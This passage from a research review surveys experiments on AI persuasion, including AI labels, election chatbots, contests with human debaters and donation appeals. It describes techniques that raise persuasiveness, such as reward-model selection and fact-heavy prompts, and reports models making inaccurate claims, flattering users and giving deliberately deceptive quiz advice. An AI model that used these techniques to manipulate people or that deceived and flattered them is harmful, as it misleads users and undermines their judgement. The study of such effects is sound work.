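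The same experiment compared GPT-4 with eight professional political consultants, a harder test than Anthropic's comparison with amateurs. GPT-4's ordinary messages beat theirs by 3.0 points when arguing for a position and 2.4 when arguing against one. All of this advantage came from right-leaning messages, such as those against vaccine mandates, and all eight consultants were Democrats. On left-leaning messages, GPT-4 and the consultants did about equally well. The consultants' right-leaning messages were as long as their others, so they don't seem to have put less effort into them, but they may have been worse at arguing for positions they didn't hold. They also wrote alone and in an unfamiliar format. The fairest reading is that GPT-4 matched the professionals when they argued for their own side, which would be enough to interest campaigns because they have to pay consultants.

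### Telling readers that an AI wrote it

GPT-4's instructions in that experiment included passing as human, and it seems to have succeeded. About 22% of the people who read its messages guessed that an AI had written them, compared with 25% of those who read the consultants' messages. If readers can't recognize AI-written messages, labels could identify them, and several legislatures have considered making such labels compulsory.

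In *Labeling messages as AI-generated does not reduce their persuasive effects* (2026), Gallegos, Shani and colleagues tested whether labels would make AI-written messages less persuasive. Each of 1,601 Americans read a message in favour of one of four policies: research on geoengineering, importing medicines, paying college athletes, or making social media platforms liable for content. According to the 2025 preprint, GPT-4o wrote all four messages and the researchers corrected factual errors by hand. They told some participants that an "expert AI model" had written the message, told others that a human policy expert had written it, and told the rest nothing about the author.

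Support rose by an average of 9.74 points. Every group saw a message, so only the comparison between the randomly assigned labels is reliable. People who saw the AI label moved 1.04 points less than those who saw the human label and 0.11 points more than those who saw no label. Neither difference was statistically significant. The 95% confidence interval for the difference between the AI label and no label runs from −1.73 to 1.96, so the AI label might have reduced the rise by as much as a little under a fifth, but probably not by more.

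Disbelief doesn't explain the result, because 94.6% of the people who saw the AI label accepted it. When Gallegos and colleagues excluded everyone who doubted their label, the gap between the AI and human labels grew to 1.82 points, just short of statistical significance. Older participants moved about 3 points less with the AI label than with the human one. For most readers in this experiment, though, the messages did not persuade by letting them think a human was addressing them, as some suspect AI persuasion does. Concealing the author may still wrong readers even when it adds little to a message's effect.

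Other studies have found that people respond less favourably to messages labelled as AI-written. Rogiers and colleagues describe an experiment in which people judged the same arguments less persuasive when they were attributed to an AI than to a human. These ratings don't measure whether anyone's opinion changed. *Can AI Generate Useful Messages for Smoking Cessation Campaigns?* summarises work by Karinshak and colleagues, who found that people rated AI-written vaccination messages above those of the US Centers for Disease Control until they knew the sources, and then preferred the agency's. It may be easier for an AI to equal an anonymous "policy expert" than an institution that readers know. Labels also have a larger effect on images than on arguments. In *Labeling AI-generated media online*, labels reduced belief in the claims that AI-generated images implied, by 0.21 SD in one experiment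 and 0.25 SD in another. This is probably because a photograph is evidence only if a camera took it, whereas an argument can be just as good whoever wrote it.

A second Stanford team, Louise Lu, Zakary Tormala and Adam Duhachek, found that people can be more receptive to an opposing argument when they think an AI wrote it. In four experiments with 2,061 participants, people read a message that opposed their own view. The researchers had prepared the messages themselves, but told some readers that a person had written them and others that an AI had. Stanford University reports that readers who thought the author was an AI were also more willing to share the argument and look for more information, and felt less hostile to the other side. They regarded the AI as better informed, less biased and less intent on persuading them than a person would be.

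This result may not contradict the labelling experiment, because the two teams measured different things. Lu's team mainly measured openness, and a person can be open to an argument and still reject it. The team also found some evidence of changed attitudes, which it calls preliminary. The human authors differed too. Readers may see a person who argues against their view on vaccines as an opponent with an agenda, and an AI as neutral by comparison. Gallegos and colleagues compared the AI with a trained policy expert on subjects that few people fight about, so the AI had no such advantage. Both results could hold if an AI label helps mainly where readers would distrust a human. The label would then help because readers assume that no motive lies behind the message, which is false whenever somebody has prompted the AI to persuade them. Testing a warning about that motive is different from testing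 a label that names the author.

*Can AI-Attributed News Challenge Partisan News Selection?* (Zoizner, Matthes and colleagues, 2025) challenges the finding about openness more directly. In an experiment with 2,011 Americans, people trusted news attributed to AI as little as news from the opposing political side, and were as unwilling to read it. Lu's participants, however, already had the message in front of them. Attributing an unwelcome argument to an AI may make it easier to accept without making people more willing to read it in the first place.

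### What an average of these studies means

Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel (2025), in *A Meta-Analysis of the Persuasive Power of Large Language Models*, pooled the experiments that compared AI and human persuaders directly. Their search, which ended in May 2025, turned up 112 papers, of which only seven met their criteria. These gave 12 estimates from 17,422 participants, seven from single messages and five from conversations. To put them on one scale, they used Hedges' *g*, which is roughly

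$$g \approx \frac{\bar{Y}_{\text{AI}} - \bar{Y}_{\text{human}}}{\text{SD}}$$

with a small correction for small samples. The pooled value was 0.02, with a 95% confidence interval from −0.048 to 0.093. On a 100-point scale with an SD of 25, that is half a point in the AI's favour, and anything from 1.2 points against it to 2.3 points for it would be plausible.

The estimates varied a great deal around this average. Hölbling and colleagues calculate that about 76% of the variation reflects real differences between the studies rather than chance. The average is good evidence against a general rule that AI is more persuasive than people, or the reverse, but poor evidence that the two are equally persuasive in any particular setting, because clear advantages for AI in some settings and for people in others can also average out near zero.

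The average is even harder to interpret because the studies measured different outcomes and tested different AI systems, from GPT-3 to Claude 3.7 Sonnet. One study counted how often people followed a persuader's advice in a quiz, several measured support for policies, and one asked readers how effective a vaccination message seemed. These outcomes remain different even when they are expressed in the same unit.

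Hölbling and colleagues tried to explain the variation using the AI model, the subject and whether people could reply. No factor had a significant effect alone. Together they accounted for 82% of the differences between studies, and conversations appeared to favour AI much more than single messages did. But the researchers estimated six numbers from 12 results, and they warn that their equation may fit the data too closely. It also ranked GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 above GPT-4 in persuasiveness, which is hard to believe.

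Finally, *g* compares the AI with a human, so it doesn't measure how much either one changed opinions. It would be zero if both had shifted opinion by 10 points or if neither had shifted it at all.

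## Experiments with AI conversations

In a conversation, the driver can reply, so researchers can no longer decide exactly what she reads. They can choose only the model, its training and its instructions, and they have to check the transcripts afterwards to see which arguments it produced.

*The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, by Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (*Science*, December 2025), reports the largest experiments of this kind. In three experiments with 76,977 responses from British adults, 19 language models argued for positions on 707 political issues. Conversations averaged seven turns and nine minutes, although participants could leave after two turns and still be paid. A 200-word message from GPT-4.5 moved opinion by 6.9 points, and a conversation with the model moved it by 3.6 points more. A month after people talked with GPT-4o, 36% to 42% of the effect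 remained.

### Four ways to make a chatbot more persuasive

Larger models persuaded somewhat better. Hackenburg and colleagues measured size by the computation used to train a model, and gave a set of open models the same post-training so that little else would differ. Among these models, each tenfold increase in computation moved opinion by another 1.8 points. Among commercial models, whose developers post-train them in different and secret ways, size barely predicted persuasiveness. The March 2025 version of GPT-4o moved opinion by 11.8 points and Grok-3 by only 9.1, although Grok-3 took an estimated twelve times as much computation to train. The August 2024 version of GPT-4o, probably the same size as the later one, moved it by 8.6. In a direct comparison, the two versions differed by 3.5 points, which is more than the researchers would expect from making today's leading models a hundred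 times larger.

The researchers also trained models specifically to persuade. One method, supervised fine-tuning, trained a model to imitate about 9,000 of the most persuasive conversations from an earlier experiment, and had no clear effect. The other used a reward model, a separate program trained on 56,283 conversations to predict how far a person's opinion would move. At each turn the chatbot drafted at least 12 replies, the reward model scored them, and the participant saw only the highest-scoring one. This added 2.3 points to the persuasive effect of open models. According to the study's 2025 preprint, it raised the effect of one small model, Llama-3.1-8B, from about 6 points to about 9, at least as high as that of the older GPT-4o. Someone with modest equipment could therefore build a persuasive chatbot without any developer's safeguards. Commercial models gained much less, perhaps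 because their drafts were so similar that choosing among them made little difference.

The wording of the prompt also affected how persuasive the model was. A basic prompt told the model only to be as persuasive as it could, while others recommended a technique from research on persuasion. The most successful prompt told it to supply facts and evidence. Two techniques that human campaigners use did worse than the basic prompt: moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, in which the persuader listens without judgement and exchanges personal experiences.

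Personalisation had the smallest effect, adding no more than a point with any method. Some models received the participant's own explanation of their view, and others had also learned from data such as age and party. Argyle and colleagues' experiment with tailored messages could not have detected a benefit this small. The comparison may still understate the effect of personal information, because even a chatbot that starts with none learns something about the participant from their first reply.

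The table gives each gain beside the effect it started from, in points on the 100-point scale.

| Change | Starting effect | Gain | Relative gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times more training computation | 10.6 | 1.6 | 15% |
| Reward model, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 | 32% |
| Reward model, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 | 6% |
| March 2025 GPT-4o instead of August 2024 | 8.6 | 3.5 | 41% |
| Information prompt instead of basic prompt | 8.3 | 2.3 | 27% |
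| Personalisation | 8.5 | 0.4 | 5% |

Hackenburg and colleagues report in their abstract that post-training increased persuasiveness by as much as 51% and prompting by 27%. The 51% figure most likely refers to the small Llama model, whose effect started low and rose by about half.

### Facts, true and false

The changes that made models more persuasive also tended to make them produce more fact-checkable claims, which Hackenburg and colleagues counted in each conversation. The newer GPT-4o made more than 25 claims per conversation under the information prompt and fewer than 10 under other prompts. Across the eight prompts, each additional claim was associated with about 0.3 points more persuasion. The number of claims accounted for 44% of the variation in persuasiveness across all the conditions. An AI can produce such claims faster than any human, which may also give it an advantage over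 human persuaders.

However, the number of claims was not randomly assigned. A prompt that asks for facts may also make the AI sound more confident or organise its case better, and the effects of those changes would then be wrongly attributed to the number of claims.

The additional claims were also less reliable. A language model with access to web search rated the accuracy of 466,769 claims, and its ratings closely matched those of professional fact-checkers on a sample. It judged 81% of all claims accurate. For the newer GPT-4o, it judged 62% accurate under the information prompt and 78% under a different prompt. This version was also 12.5 percentage points less accurate than the older, less persuasive one.

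The falsehoods may not be what made the model persuasive. Telling a large Llama model to use fabricated information did not make it more persuasive, and the number of inaccurate claims did not predict persuasion once the researchers controlled for the total number of claims. They lean towards treating inaccuracy as a by-product, which would make sense if a model that has to keep making factual claims runs out of accurate ones. But the instruction to fabricate was a weak test, because it raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points. In Anthropic's experiment with single messages, the prompt that allowed invention produced the most persuasive arguments.

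A campaign that cared only about winning would combine the best model, prompt, training and personal data. Hackenburg and colleagues estimate that such an AI would move opinion by 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across the conditions they tested. Among people who disagreed at the start, it would move opinion by about 26 points, compared with an average of 15.2. It would make 22.5 claims per conversation, 30% of them inaccurate, compared with 5.6 claims, 16% of them inaccurate, in the average condition. A person talking to it would read nearly seven inaccurate claims instead of about one, even if nobody had asked the AI to lie.

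### Elections and campaign adverts

Many people have probably given little thought to most of those 707 issues, so a preference between presidential candidates should be harder to shift. Lin, Czarnek and colleagues tested this in the 2024 American presidential election and the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland (*Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, *Nature*, 2025). They randomly assigned participants to talk with an AI that argued for one of the top two candidates.

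In *Persuading voters using human–artificial intelligence dialogues*, an AI that argued for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters in the United States 3.9 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, voters who opposed the AI's candidate moved about 10 points. Americans may have moved less because they had already heard so much about both candidates. Even so, the effects were larger than researchers usually find for video adverts. The paper also reports a large effect on support for a Massachusetts ballot measure to legalise psychedelic drugs. About a third of the persuasion lasted more than a month, according to a summary of the paper.

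Nature Asia (2025) reports that facts and evidence, for instance about policy, persuaded people better than arguments about a candidate's character. But in all three countries, the models arguing for right-wing candidates made more inaccurate claims than those arguing for their opponents. Chiara Vargiu and Alessandro Nai, political scientists quoted by Nature Asia, attribute the gap to imbalances in what the models "know". The models made these claims despite instructions to remain truthful, so a campaign can't rely on such instructions to keep its chatbot accurate. Two rival campaigns could also give the same model the same instruction to be truthful and still mislead their audiences to different degrees.

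Comparing an AI's effect with the effects of adverts in older studies is risky because the audiences and surveys differ. Chen, Kalla and Le (2026) avoided this in *Benchmarking Political Persuasion Risks Across Frontier Large Language Models* by testing both in one experiment. In August 2025, they assigned Americans to watch a 30-to-60-second video, talk with one of four AI models, or watch something unrelated to politics. The video and the AI both argued that illegal immigrants should be eligible for in-state tuition at state colleges. The video raised support by 13.5 percentage points and the AI by 20.3.

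A similar comparison on the minimum wage failed because the survey showed a blank page instead of the advert. So Chen and colleagues took an advert's effect from an earlier study and adjusted it for differences between the samples. The adjusted effect was 5.9 points, compared with 13.6 for the AI.

These results do not show that an AI argues better than the person in the video, because the AI had more time to make its case. The advert took a minute at most, whereas the typical conversation ran to seven turns, with 614 words from the chatbot. A campaign would also have to consider how many people each method reaches, since showing a voter an advert is much easier than drawing her into a debate about college fees.

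The models also differed in how persuasive they were. In November 2025, Chen and colleagues ran a second experiment in which four models argued against whatever the participant already believed, bringing the totals to seven models and 19,145 people. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had the largest effect (18.7 points), followed by GPT-5, Gemini 3 and Grok 4 (11.8 points). A Claude model had also come first in August, when Grok 4 was worst or nearly worst. The combined figures are imprecise, but on the minimum wage alone, Claude's lead over Grok (16.7 points to 10.7) is too large to attribute to chance.

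Chen and colleagues reused Hackenburg and colleagues' information prompt in August and found no overall benefit. It reduced GPT-4.1's persuasive effect from 17.1 points to 12.7. In November, an information prompt coincided with a fall for GPT-5 from 20.4 points to 11.0. Claude and Grok were slightly more persuasive with an information prompt in both experiments, but the differences were well within the margin of error. The evidence that the prompt hurt GPT-4.1 is stronger than the evidence that it helped any other model.

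To look for an explanation, they had a language model rate 4,790 conversations for ten persuasive strategies. Conversations with more named sources and numbers did not produce larger changes of opinion. Opinions did change more when the AI urged people to act, for example by signing a petition, and GPT-5 urged action unusually often under the plain prompt. However, an AI may propose a petition mainly to people who have already changed their minds, in which case the change of opinion leads to the proposal. Another possibility is that newer models offer the most useful facts without a special prompt, and that asking for more facts displaces something else that works.

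Chen and colleagues measured agreement, so we can't infer from their results whether anyone signed a petition. Chatbots' effects on attitudes and on political action could even be uncorrelated. If so, the chatbot that changes opinions most would be no more likely than any other to get people to sign a petition or vote, and ranking chatbots by opinion change would be of little use to a campaign that needs turnout.

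### Removing one ingredient at a time

A more direct way to test whether facts matter is ablation, which means removing one ingredient and running the experiment again. If the effect shrinks, the ingredient was contributing to it. In *Just the Facts*, Costello, Pennycook and Rand (2026) used this method to study why conversations with AI reduce belief in conspiracy theories.

Each of the 2,193 participants described a conspiracy theory they believed and the evidence that had convinced them. A language model condensed this into one statement, which the participant rated from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). In the full version, an AI then argued against the theory for several turns, and the participant rated the statement again. The first experiment, which used GPT-4 and had 1,290 participants, compared the full version with several others.

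| Version | What the researchers changed | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|---|
| Full dialogue | Nothing | 10.9 |
| No Facts | Told the AI to persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 |
| Just-the-Facts | Told the AI to inform, not persuade | 11.6 |
| Concise | Told the AI to keep its replies as short as possible | 13.8 |
| Overt | Told participants that the AI would try to change their minds | 9.1 |
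| Adversarial | Presented the conversation as a debate | 11.9 |

Only the No Facts instruction clearly weakened the effect. The AI still told people that their theory was false, but it relied on stories, analogies and appeals to emotion, such as asking a believer in a 9/11 conspiracy to think of the victims. It made fewer than one specific factual claim per conversation, compared with about 13 in the other versions.

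The second experiment used GPT-5.2 and had 903 participants. Belief fell by 14.6 points after the full dialogue and by 1.4 points after a chat about an unrelated topic, such as cats and dogs, so regression to the mean explains very little of the change. A single message that addressed the participant's own theory reduced belief by 11.8 points.

The versions that made no clear difference could still have made a moderate one. Costello and colleagues had enough participants in the first experiment to reliably detect a change of 6 or 7 points, which is more than half of the full effect. Stating the AI's aim could have reduced the effect by up to 6 points or increased it by up to 2.5. But it clearly didn't remove the effect, and participants in the election experiments also knew that the AI would try to persuade them. The single message kept an estimated 79% of the full dialogue's effect, with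 a plausible range of 58% to 101%.

That range helps to reconcile studies that seem to disagree about conversation. Hackenburg and colleagues found that dialogue was 41 to 52% more persuasive than a message, while Argyle and colleagues tried two kinds of dialogue and found that neither clearly beat a message. But the messages in Argyle's study had such small effects that the same percentage gain would have been too small to detect. Dialogue probably does help, but by less than one might expect from watching a good canvasser.

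The Concise version's result is harder to reconcile with the idea that more facts persuade more. This version cut the AI's words by half and its claims from 26.2 to 17.7 per conversation. If each claim added 0.3 points, as in the British experiments, the cut would have lost about 2.6 points. Instead, the Concise version did an estimated 2.7 points better than the full version, and the range of plausible values, from 1.5 points worse to 6.9 better, excludes such a loss. The comparison is rough, because the two teams counted claims differently and studied different subjects, but it suggests that people who already have a reason for their belief may need a fact that addresses that reason more than they need many facts. The driver who thinks the charge would only push traffic into the next street needs to know what happened to traffic in such streets, and twenty facts about asthma may not help.

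Chen and colleagues point out that forbidding a model to use facts may make it worse at conversation generally, which may explain some of the loss of persuasiveness in the No Facts result. The instruction also removed several things at once, including sources, precise details and reasoned rebuttal, and Costello and colleagues acknowledge that they did not separate the effects of these. They add that depriving the AI of facts also made it much less persuasive in the Canadian and Polish election experiments. The result is therefore less likely to be specific to conspiracy theories, though worse conversation may also explain some of the loss in those experiments.

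### Influence without an instruction to persuade

In most of these experiments, the AI was told to persuade. Many people discuss politics with chatbots that have no such instructions, and increasingly they do so by voice. In *The AI's Poker Face* (Frantzi, Hogan and colleagues, 2026), British participants talked with GPT-4o by voice for about ten minutes about whether feminism has gone too far or not far enough. The model was instructed to hold one of these positions, or neither, but never to persuade. A control group recorded their own views without talking to an AI. The 616 people in the final sample answered on a scale from 0 (not far enough) to 10 (too far).

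Compared with the control group, people moved 0.96 points towards "not far enough" when the AI argued for that view, and 0.38 points towards "too far" when it argued for that one. When the AI had no assigned side, people still moved 0.37 points towards "not far enough". If training has given a model a leaning, its developer can therefore influence opinion without intending to.

The model also argued differently for the two sides. When it argued that feminism had not gone far enough, it addressed the stated reasons of 83% of the people who disagreed. When it argued the opposite, it did so for 24%, and it hedged and changed the subject more. Frantzi and colleagues suspect that the second position conflicted with what the model had learned in training. They also acknowledge that there may be fewer widely accepted arguments for it, and a study of one topic and one model can't rule this out.

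The study also tested whether flattery explains AI persuasion. Sycophancy, or agreeing with users and avoiding any real challenge to them, appeared in 87% to 98% of conversations, depending on the group. People who encountered it felt that the AI agreed with them more and rated it as more persuasive, but their opinions did not shift more. But so few conversations lacked sycophancy that the analysis could have missed an effect of half a point, which is more than the entire shift in the "too far" group. The ratings are more informative, as another case in which how persuasive an AI seemed did not match how much it changed people's minds.

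### Evidence or the appearance of evidence

The psychologist Tom Stafford draws an encouraging conclusion from this kind of research, that people respond to evidence. If he is right, an AI persuades largely by giving people evidence, as a well-informed friend would. The conspiracy experiments support him most. In Costello and colleagues' second experiment, 23% of those who began on the "true" side of the scale ended on the "false" side after the full dialogue, although many psychologists had thought that facts could not change such believers' minds. Facts did much more than sympathy or stories, and the participants who changed their minds mostly said that facts and logic had convinced them.

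A more troubling interpretation is that people respond to whatever looks like evidence, such as a precise figure with a named source, whether or not it is true. GPT-4o became more persuasive as its claims became less accurate. Science News' *Chatbots spewing facts, and falsehoods, can sway voters* reports that AIs persuade equally well when they lie. In *Political persuasion by artificial intelligence*, the political scientist Lisa Argyle writes that the democratic ideal in which the better argument wins depends on people being able to consider reliable information about many positions.

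Both readings may be true of the same person. The driver who changes her mind over invented bus times is responding to reasons, since faster buses would be a reason to support the charge. She isn't foolish to believe the figures if most of what chatbots have told her before was accurate. Her reasoning is sound, but it relies on what the AI told her. To separate the two readings, researchers would have to show people true and false claims that look equally well supported, and give only some people the time and means to check them. If real bus times moved her further than invented ones only when she could look them up, she would care about the truth but be unable to recognise it without checking. Most of the conversation experiments did not compare true and false claims in this way, though experiments in which an AI argues for conspiracy theories come closer.

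## Contests between AI and human persuaders

A campaign that can send either a chatbot or a person to talk with the driver will want to know which is more likely to persuade her. In the studies that Hölbling and colleagues pooled, the average difference in persuasiveness between AI and humans was close to zero, but human persuaders vary a great deal. Someone paid a few pounds to type arguments into a survey is easier to outperform than a professional fundraiser, and a fundraiser who does well on doorsteps may do badly in a chat window. A claim that AI is "more persuasive than humans" is therefore hard to interpret without knowing who the humans were, what they stood to gain by succeeding and how they could communicate.

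Linch (2026) sorts human opponents into rough tiers in *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, an article for the research organisation Forethought. The lowest tier is the median person, and the next is the median professional at a professional task, such as a salesperson making a sale. Above both are the best people at one kind of persuasion, such as Bill Clinton in face-to-face political discussion. An AI might surpass a tier in text chat but fall short of it in a televised debate.

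### Two earlier contests

In *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, Salvi, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues (2025) had 900 Americans debate questions such as whether students should wear school uniforms. Each person argued an assigned side for ten minutes against GPT-4 or another participant, and rated their agreement with the proposition from 1 to 5 before and after. Some opponents received six facts about the person they were debating, including age, education and political affiliation.

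When GPT-4 had these facts, the odds that people would end up agreeing more with their opponent were 81.2% higher than when two humans debated without the facts. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't. If GPT-4 and the humans were equally persuasive, GPT-4's odds of winning a comparison would be 1 to 1. An 81.2% increase makes them 1.812 to 1, which is a 64.4% chance (1.812 ÷ 2.812). Accounts of the study often cite this 64.4%, which is GPT-4's share of the comparisons that didn't end in a tie, not the share of people it persuaded.

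The average difference was 0.36 of a step on the five-step scale. *On the Conversational Persuasiveness of Large Language Models* (2024), an earlier version of the study with 820 participants, reports the two changes that make up this difference. People who debated a human moved 0.22 of a step away from their opponent's view, and people who debated GPT-4 with access to their personal data moved 0.14 of a step towards its view. More than half of the difference therefore came from people moving away from their human opponents' views, perhaps because they had just spent ten minutes arguing against those views.

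GPT-4 beat the human persuaders when it had personal data, but without the data its lead was too small to distinguish from chance. Salvi and colleagues originally reported that the data made GPT-4 significantly more persuasive, but in an *Author Correction* (2026) they traced this result to a calculation error. The corrected comparison between GPT-4 with and without the data falls just short of significance (p = 0.07), so the study can't establish that the data made GPT-4 more persuasive.

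The humans in those debates earned the same whether or not they persuaded anyone. Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*, paid human persuaders for success. In their main experiment, 888 people took a quiz of ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Most had a partner, either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who tried to steer them towards the right answer on some questions and the wrong answer on others. Human partners earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they were promoting.

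People who took the quiz alone got 70.2% of the answers right. Truthful advice raised this by 12.2 percentage points when it came from Claude and 7.8 when it came from humans, while deceptive advice lowered it by 15.1 and 7.8 points respectively. Scores could rise by only about 30 points but fall by 70, so Claude's truthful advice produced about two-fifths of the possible gain and its deceptive advice about a fifth of the possible loss. By that measure, people were easier to lead towards the truth. But the rules forbade web searches, so the experiment didn't measure how much more truthful advice would have helped if people had been able to check it.

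Claude's lead over the human persuaders also shrank during the quiz. It started at about 13 points and fell by about one point per question, mainly because people became less willing to follow Claude's wrong advice. After Claude had argued for a wrong answer and they had stayed confident of the right one, people chose the answer Claude promoted 60.5% of the time, down from 72.6%. The same experience with a human partner made almost no difference. In a follow-up experiment, DeepSeek v3 had no significant overall lead over the human persuaders from the first experiment, though it was better than they were at misleading people.

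### From crowd workers to champion debaters

The human partners in the quiz were paid crowd workers, not experts, and they typed an average of only 14 words per question. Hackenburg and colleagues tried to give human persuaders a much better chance in their 2026 experiments. These covered 18,978 conversations with 6,923 persuadees. The AI persuaders included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, and in the political experiments they used the information prompt that had worked best in the earlier British study. Nobody told the persuadees whether their partner was a person or an AI.

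The table shows how many points on the 100-point scale each group of humans moved opinion compared with a neutral chat, and how many more points the AI moved it.

| Human persuaders | Pay and preparation | Humans' effect | AI's lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 132 random laypeople | £12 an hour; £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| 87 tournament winners | £24 an hour; top prize of £1,000; three hours of practice | 7.2 | 5.6 |
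| 19 professional canvassers | £140 an hour; top prize of £1,000; a week's notice of the issues | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| 56 elite debaters | £30 an hour; top prize of £1,000; about eight hours of paid research | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The tournament winners were crowd workers too. Over three weeks, 1,154 people competed in four elimination rounds, and roughly the most persuasive tenth went on to face the AI. The debaters had all reached at least the semi-finals of a major international competition, and four were world champions. They chose the policies by vote and had three weeks to prepare. Both groups earned a bonus for each conversation, averaging about £8, based on how persuasive they were relative to the AI.

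Anyone who tested only the random laypeople could report that the AI was nearly three times as persuasive as humans. Against the debaters, the same AI was about one and a half times as persuasive. (The lead of 4.6 points compares the debaters with the AI's average across three experiments. Compared with the AI in their own experiment, they were 6.0 points behind.)

More surprisingly, the canvassers did no better than the tournament winners, even though they worked for a British fundraising firm and had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. They may normally rely on their voices and faces, which they couldn't use in a chat window, and unlike the winners they had no practice on the platform. The nineteen canvassers, all from one firm, are also a small sample of their profession.

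An average can hide a few very persuasive individuals, so the researchers estimated each human's effect separately in the first two experiments. The highest estimate, for a debater who had received coaching, was 9.9 points, still 4.0 points below the AI's. Their method pulls extreme estimates towards the group's average, because someone with only a dozen conversations can look very persuasive by luck. Without that adjustment, 3 of the 318 estimates were significantly higher than the AI's, but chance would have produced about 16 if every human had been exactly as persuasive as the AI. With so few conversations per person, the experiments might have missed a rare human who could beat the AI, but there can't have been many such people.

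### Coaching the humans and slowing the AI

Human players of board games have improved by studying the programs that beat them. To test whether persuaders could do the same, Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back, and 43 accepted. They spent two four-hour sessions with a coaching tool that let them talk with the AI and read its prompt. The tool also showed how much each of their earlier conversations had changed the persuadee's view, and what the AI would have written in their place at any point.

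After the training, the debaters wrote 19% longer messages and made 54% more fact-checkable claims, up from about 3 to about 4.6 per conversation. But their persuasive effect grew by only 1.0 point, which could be due to chance, and the AI still led by 4.1 points. The training lasted only eight hours, so a longer course might have achieved more.

The researchers also tried handicapping the AI. It normally wrote 294 words per reply and delivered them in less than a second, whereas the debaters had written 54 words in about 95 seconds. In a constrained version, software delayed each reply by about 92 seconds and a prompt asked for short messages. Models follow word limits only loosely, so the researchers reset the requested length every day:

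$$\ell_t = \frac{\bar{E} - p_t\,\bar{M}_t}{1 - p_t}$$

Here $\ell_t$ is the length to request on day *t*, $\bar{E}$ is the target average, $\bar{M}_t$ is the model's average so far, and $p_t$ is the share of planned conversations completed. Suppose the target is 51 words and a model has averaged 60 over the first 40% of its conversations. The requested length is then (51 − 0.4 × 60) ÷ 0.6 = 45 words, which would bring the final average to 51. The constrained AI actually averaged 55 words.

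When the AI had to write at the same pace as the coached champion debaters, the two were about equally persuasive. The difference between them was 0.0 points, with a 95% confidence interval of about 1.7 points either side. The unconstrained AI moved opinion by 4.2 points more than the constrained one. The match was imperfect because conversations with the constrained AI ran to 6.4 turns, compared with 4.7 for the coached debaters, so the AI wrote about a quarter more words in total.

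### Whether more claims explain the AI's lead

Hackenburg and colleagues think the AI wins because it can fit more information into a conversation. The unconstrained AI made about 37 fact-checkable claims per conversation, and the constrained AI made about 12. Persuadees' ratings fit this explanation. The constraint lowered their ratings of the AI's arguments and of how much they learned by nearly 12 points each, but had only about half as large an effect on their enjoyment and their sense that the AI understood them.

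The researchers then compared 13 groups of conversations, some with human persuaders and some with different AI models. The average number of claims in a group, on a logarithmic scale, accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect between groups (R² = 0.89). This relationship was about as strong among the human groups alone and among the AI groups alone. Outside the constrained condition, human and AI persuaders did not differ significantly in persuasive effect once the researchers adjusted for the number of claims.

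Even a correlation this strong may not mean that making more claims persuades more people. Across 13 school classes of different ages, average height would predict average vocabulary very well, but only because older children are taller and know more words. As in the earlier British experiments, nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. A more capable model may make more claims and also choose better arguments, and a person who is starting to agree may ask questions that draw out more facts. Each of the 13 points is also an average over at least 179 conversations, so the number of claims could predict the outcome of a single conversation much less well.

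The constrained AI gives better evidence because software assigned persuadees to it at random. Something about long, fast replies clearly matters, but the constraint changed the replies' length, speed and number of claims together, so their effects can't be separated. Long replies that arrive instantly may also leave people less time to think of objections, in which case the same claims would persuade less if they came slowly.

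The claim-counting explanation does not easily account for the constrained AI's tie with the debaters. An increase from 12 claims to 37 came with a gain of 4.2 points. If persuasion rises with the logarithm of the number of claims, the constrained AI should have beaten the coached debaters by 3 to 4 points, because it made about 2.6 times as many claims. This is a rough calculation from rounded averages, but it suggests that the debaters' claims were individually more persuasive than the AI's, or that the debaters did something else that helped them persuade people. Other experiments also show that an AI can persuade without writing much. Salvi's team told GPT-4 to write only one or two sentences at each stage of the debate, and Costello and colleagues' Concise version made fewer claims but was no less persuasive.

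If claims do matter, each may add a little to the persuasive effect, or a long list may be more likely to contain the one fact a particular person cares about. People may also take a long list as a sign of a strong case without weighing the claims on it. The driver who hears 37 facts about congestion charges could be responding in any of these ways, and some involve more of her own judgement than others. The data can't distinguish between these explanations.

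Some rival explanations had little support. Liu, Salvi and colleagues suspected that confidence gave Claude part of its advantage in the quiz, because Claude used more words of complete certainty, such as "absolutely" and "definitely", and these words were associated with greater success. In the political conversations, however, the AI used fewer such words than the humans, and adjusting for them did not reduce its lead. Warmth doesn't seem to explain the lead either. Human persuaders said they had relied more on stories, the partner's values or open questions than on facts in 71% of their conversations, but they did no better in these than in the others.

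### Inaccurate claims that persuadees did not notice

The total number of claims predicted persuasion better than the number of accurate claims did (R² of 0.89 compared with 0.75). Hackenburg and colleagues also asked persuadees whether their partner had "lied or made things up". The persuadees' answers correlated at only 0.05 with the share of claims that were inaccurate, so inaccuracy explained about 0.25% of the variation in those answers.

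Inaccurate claims were also as strongly associated with feeling that one had learned a lot as accurate claims were. If the driver's chatbot had invented the bus times, she would probably have reported an informative conversation and no dishonesty, so her impression is poor evidence of whether the figures were true. The quiz takers grew wary of Claude mainly after it had argued against something they were already sure of. People who ask a chatbot about an unfamiliar policy rarely have such prior knowledge to check it against.

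Some models in these experiments were more accurate on average than the humans, and others were far less accurate. If audiences can't reject false claims themselves, accuracy depends largely on whoever trains the model and writes its prompt.

### Raising money for Save the Children

An AI that changes opinions may still fail to change behaviour, so in the donation experiment Hackenburg and colleagues had Claude Opus 4.6 compete against 18 canvassers from the firm AppcoUK. The setting favoured the canvassers in one respect, because their firm had raised money for Save the Children for seven years, collecting £824,297 from 22,583 donors.

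The AI was prompted to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves. After conversations of about ten minutes, people who spoke with the AI donated on average 14.7 pence more of their £1 bonus than people who spoke with the canvassers (95% confidence interval 11.3 to 18.1 pence).

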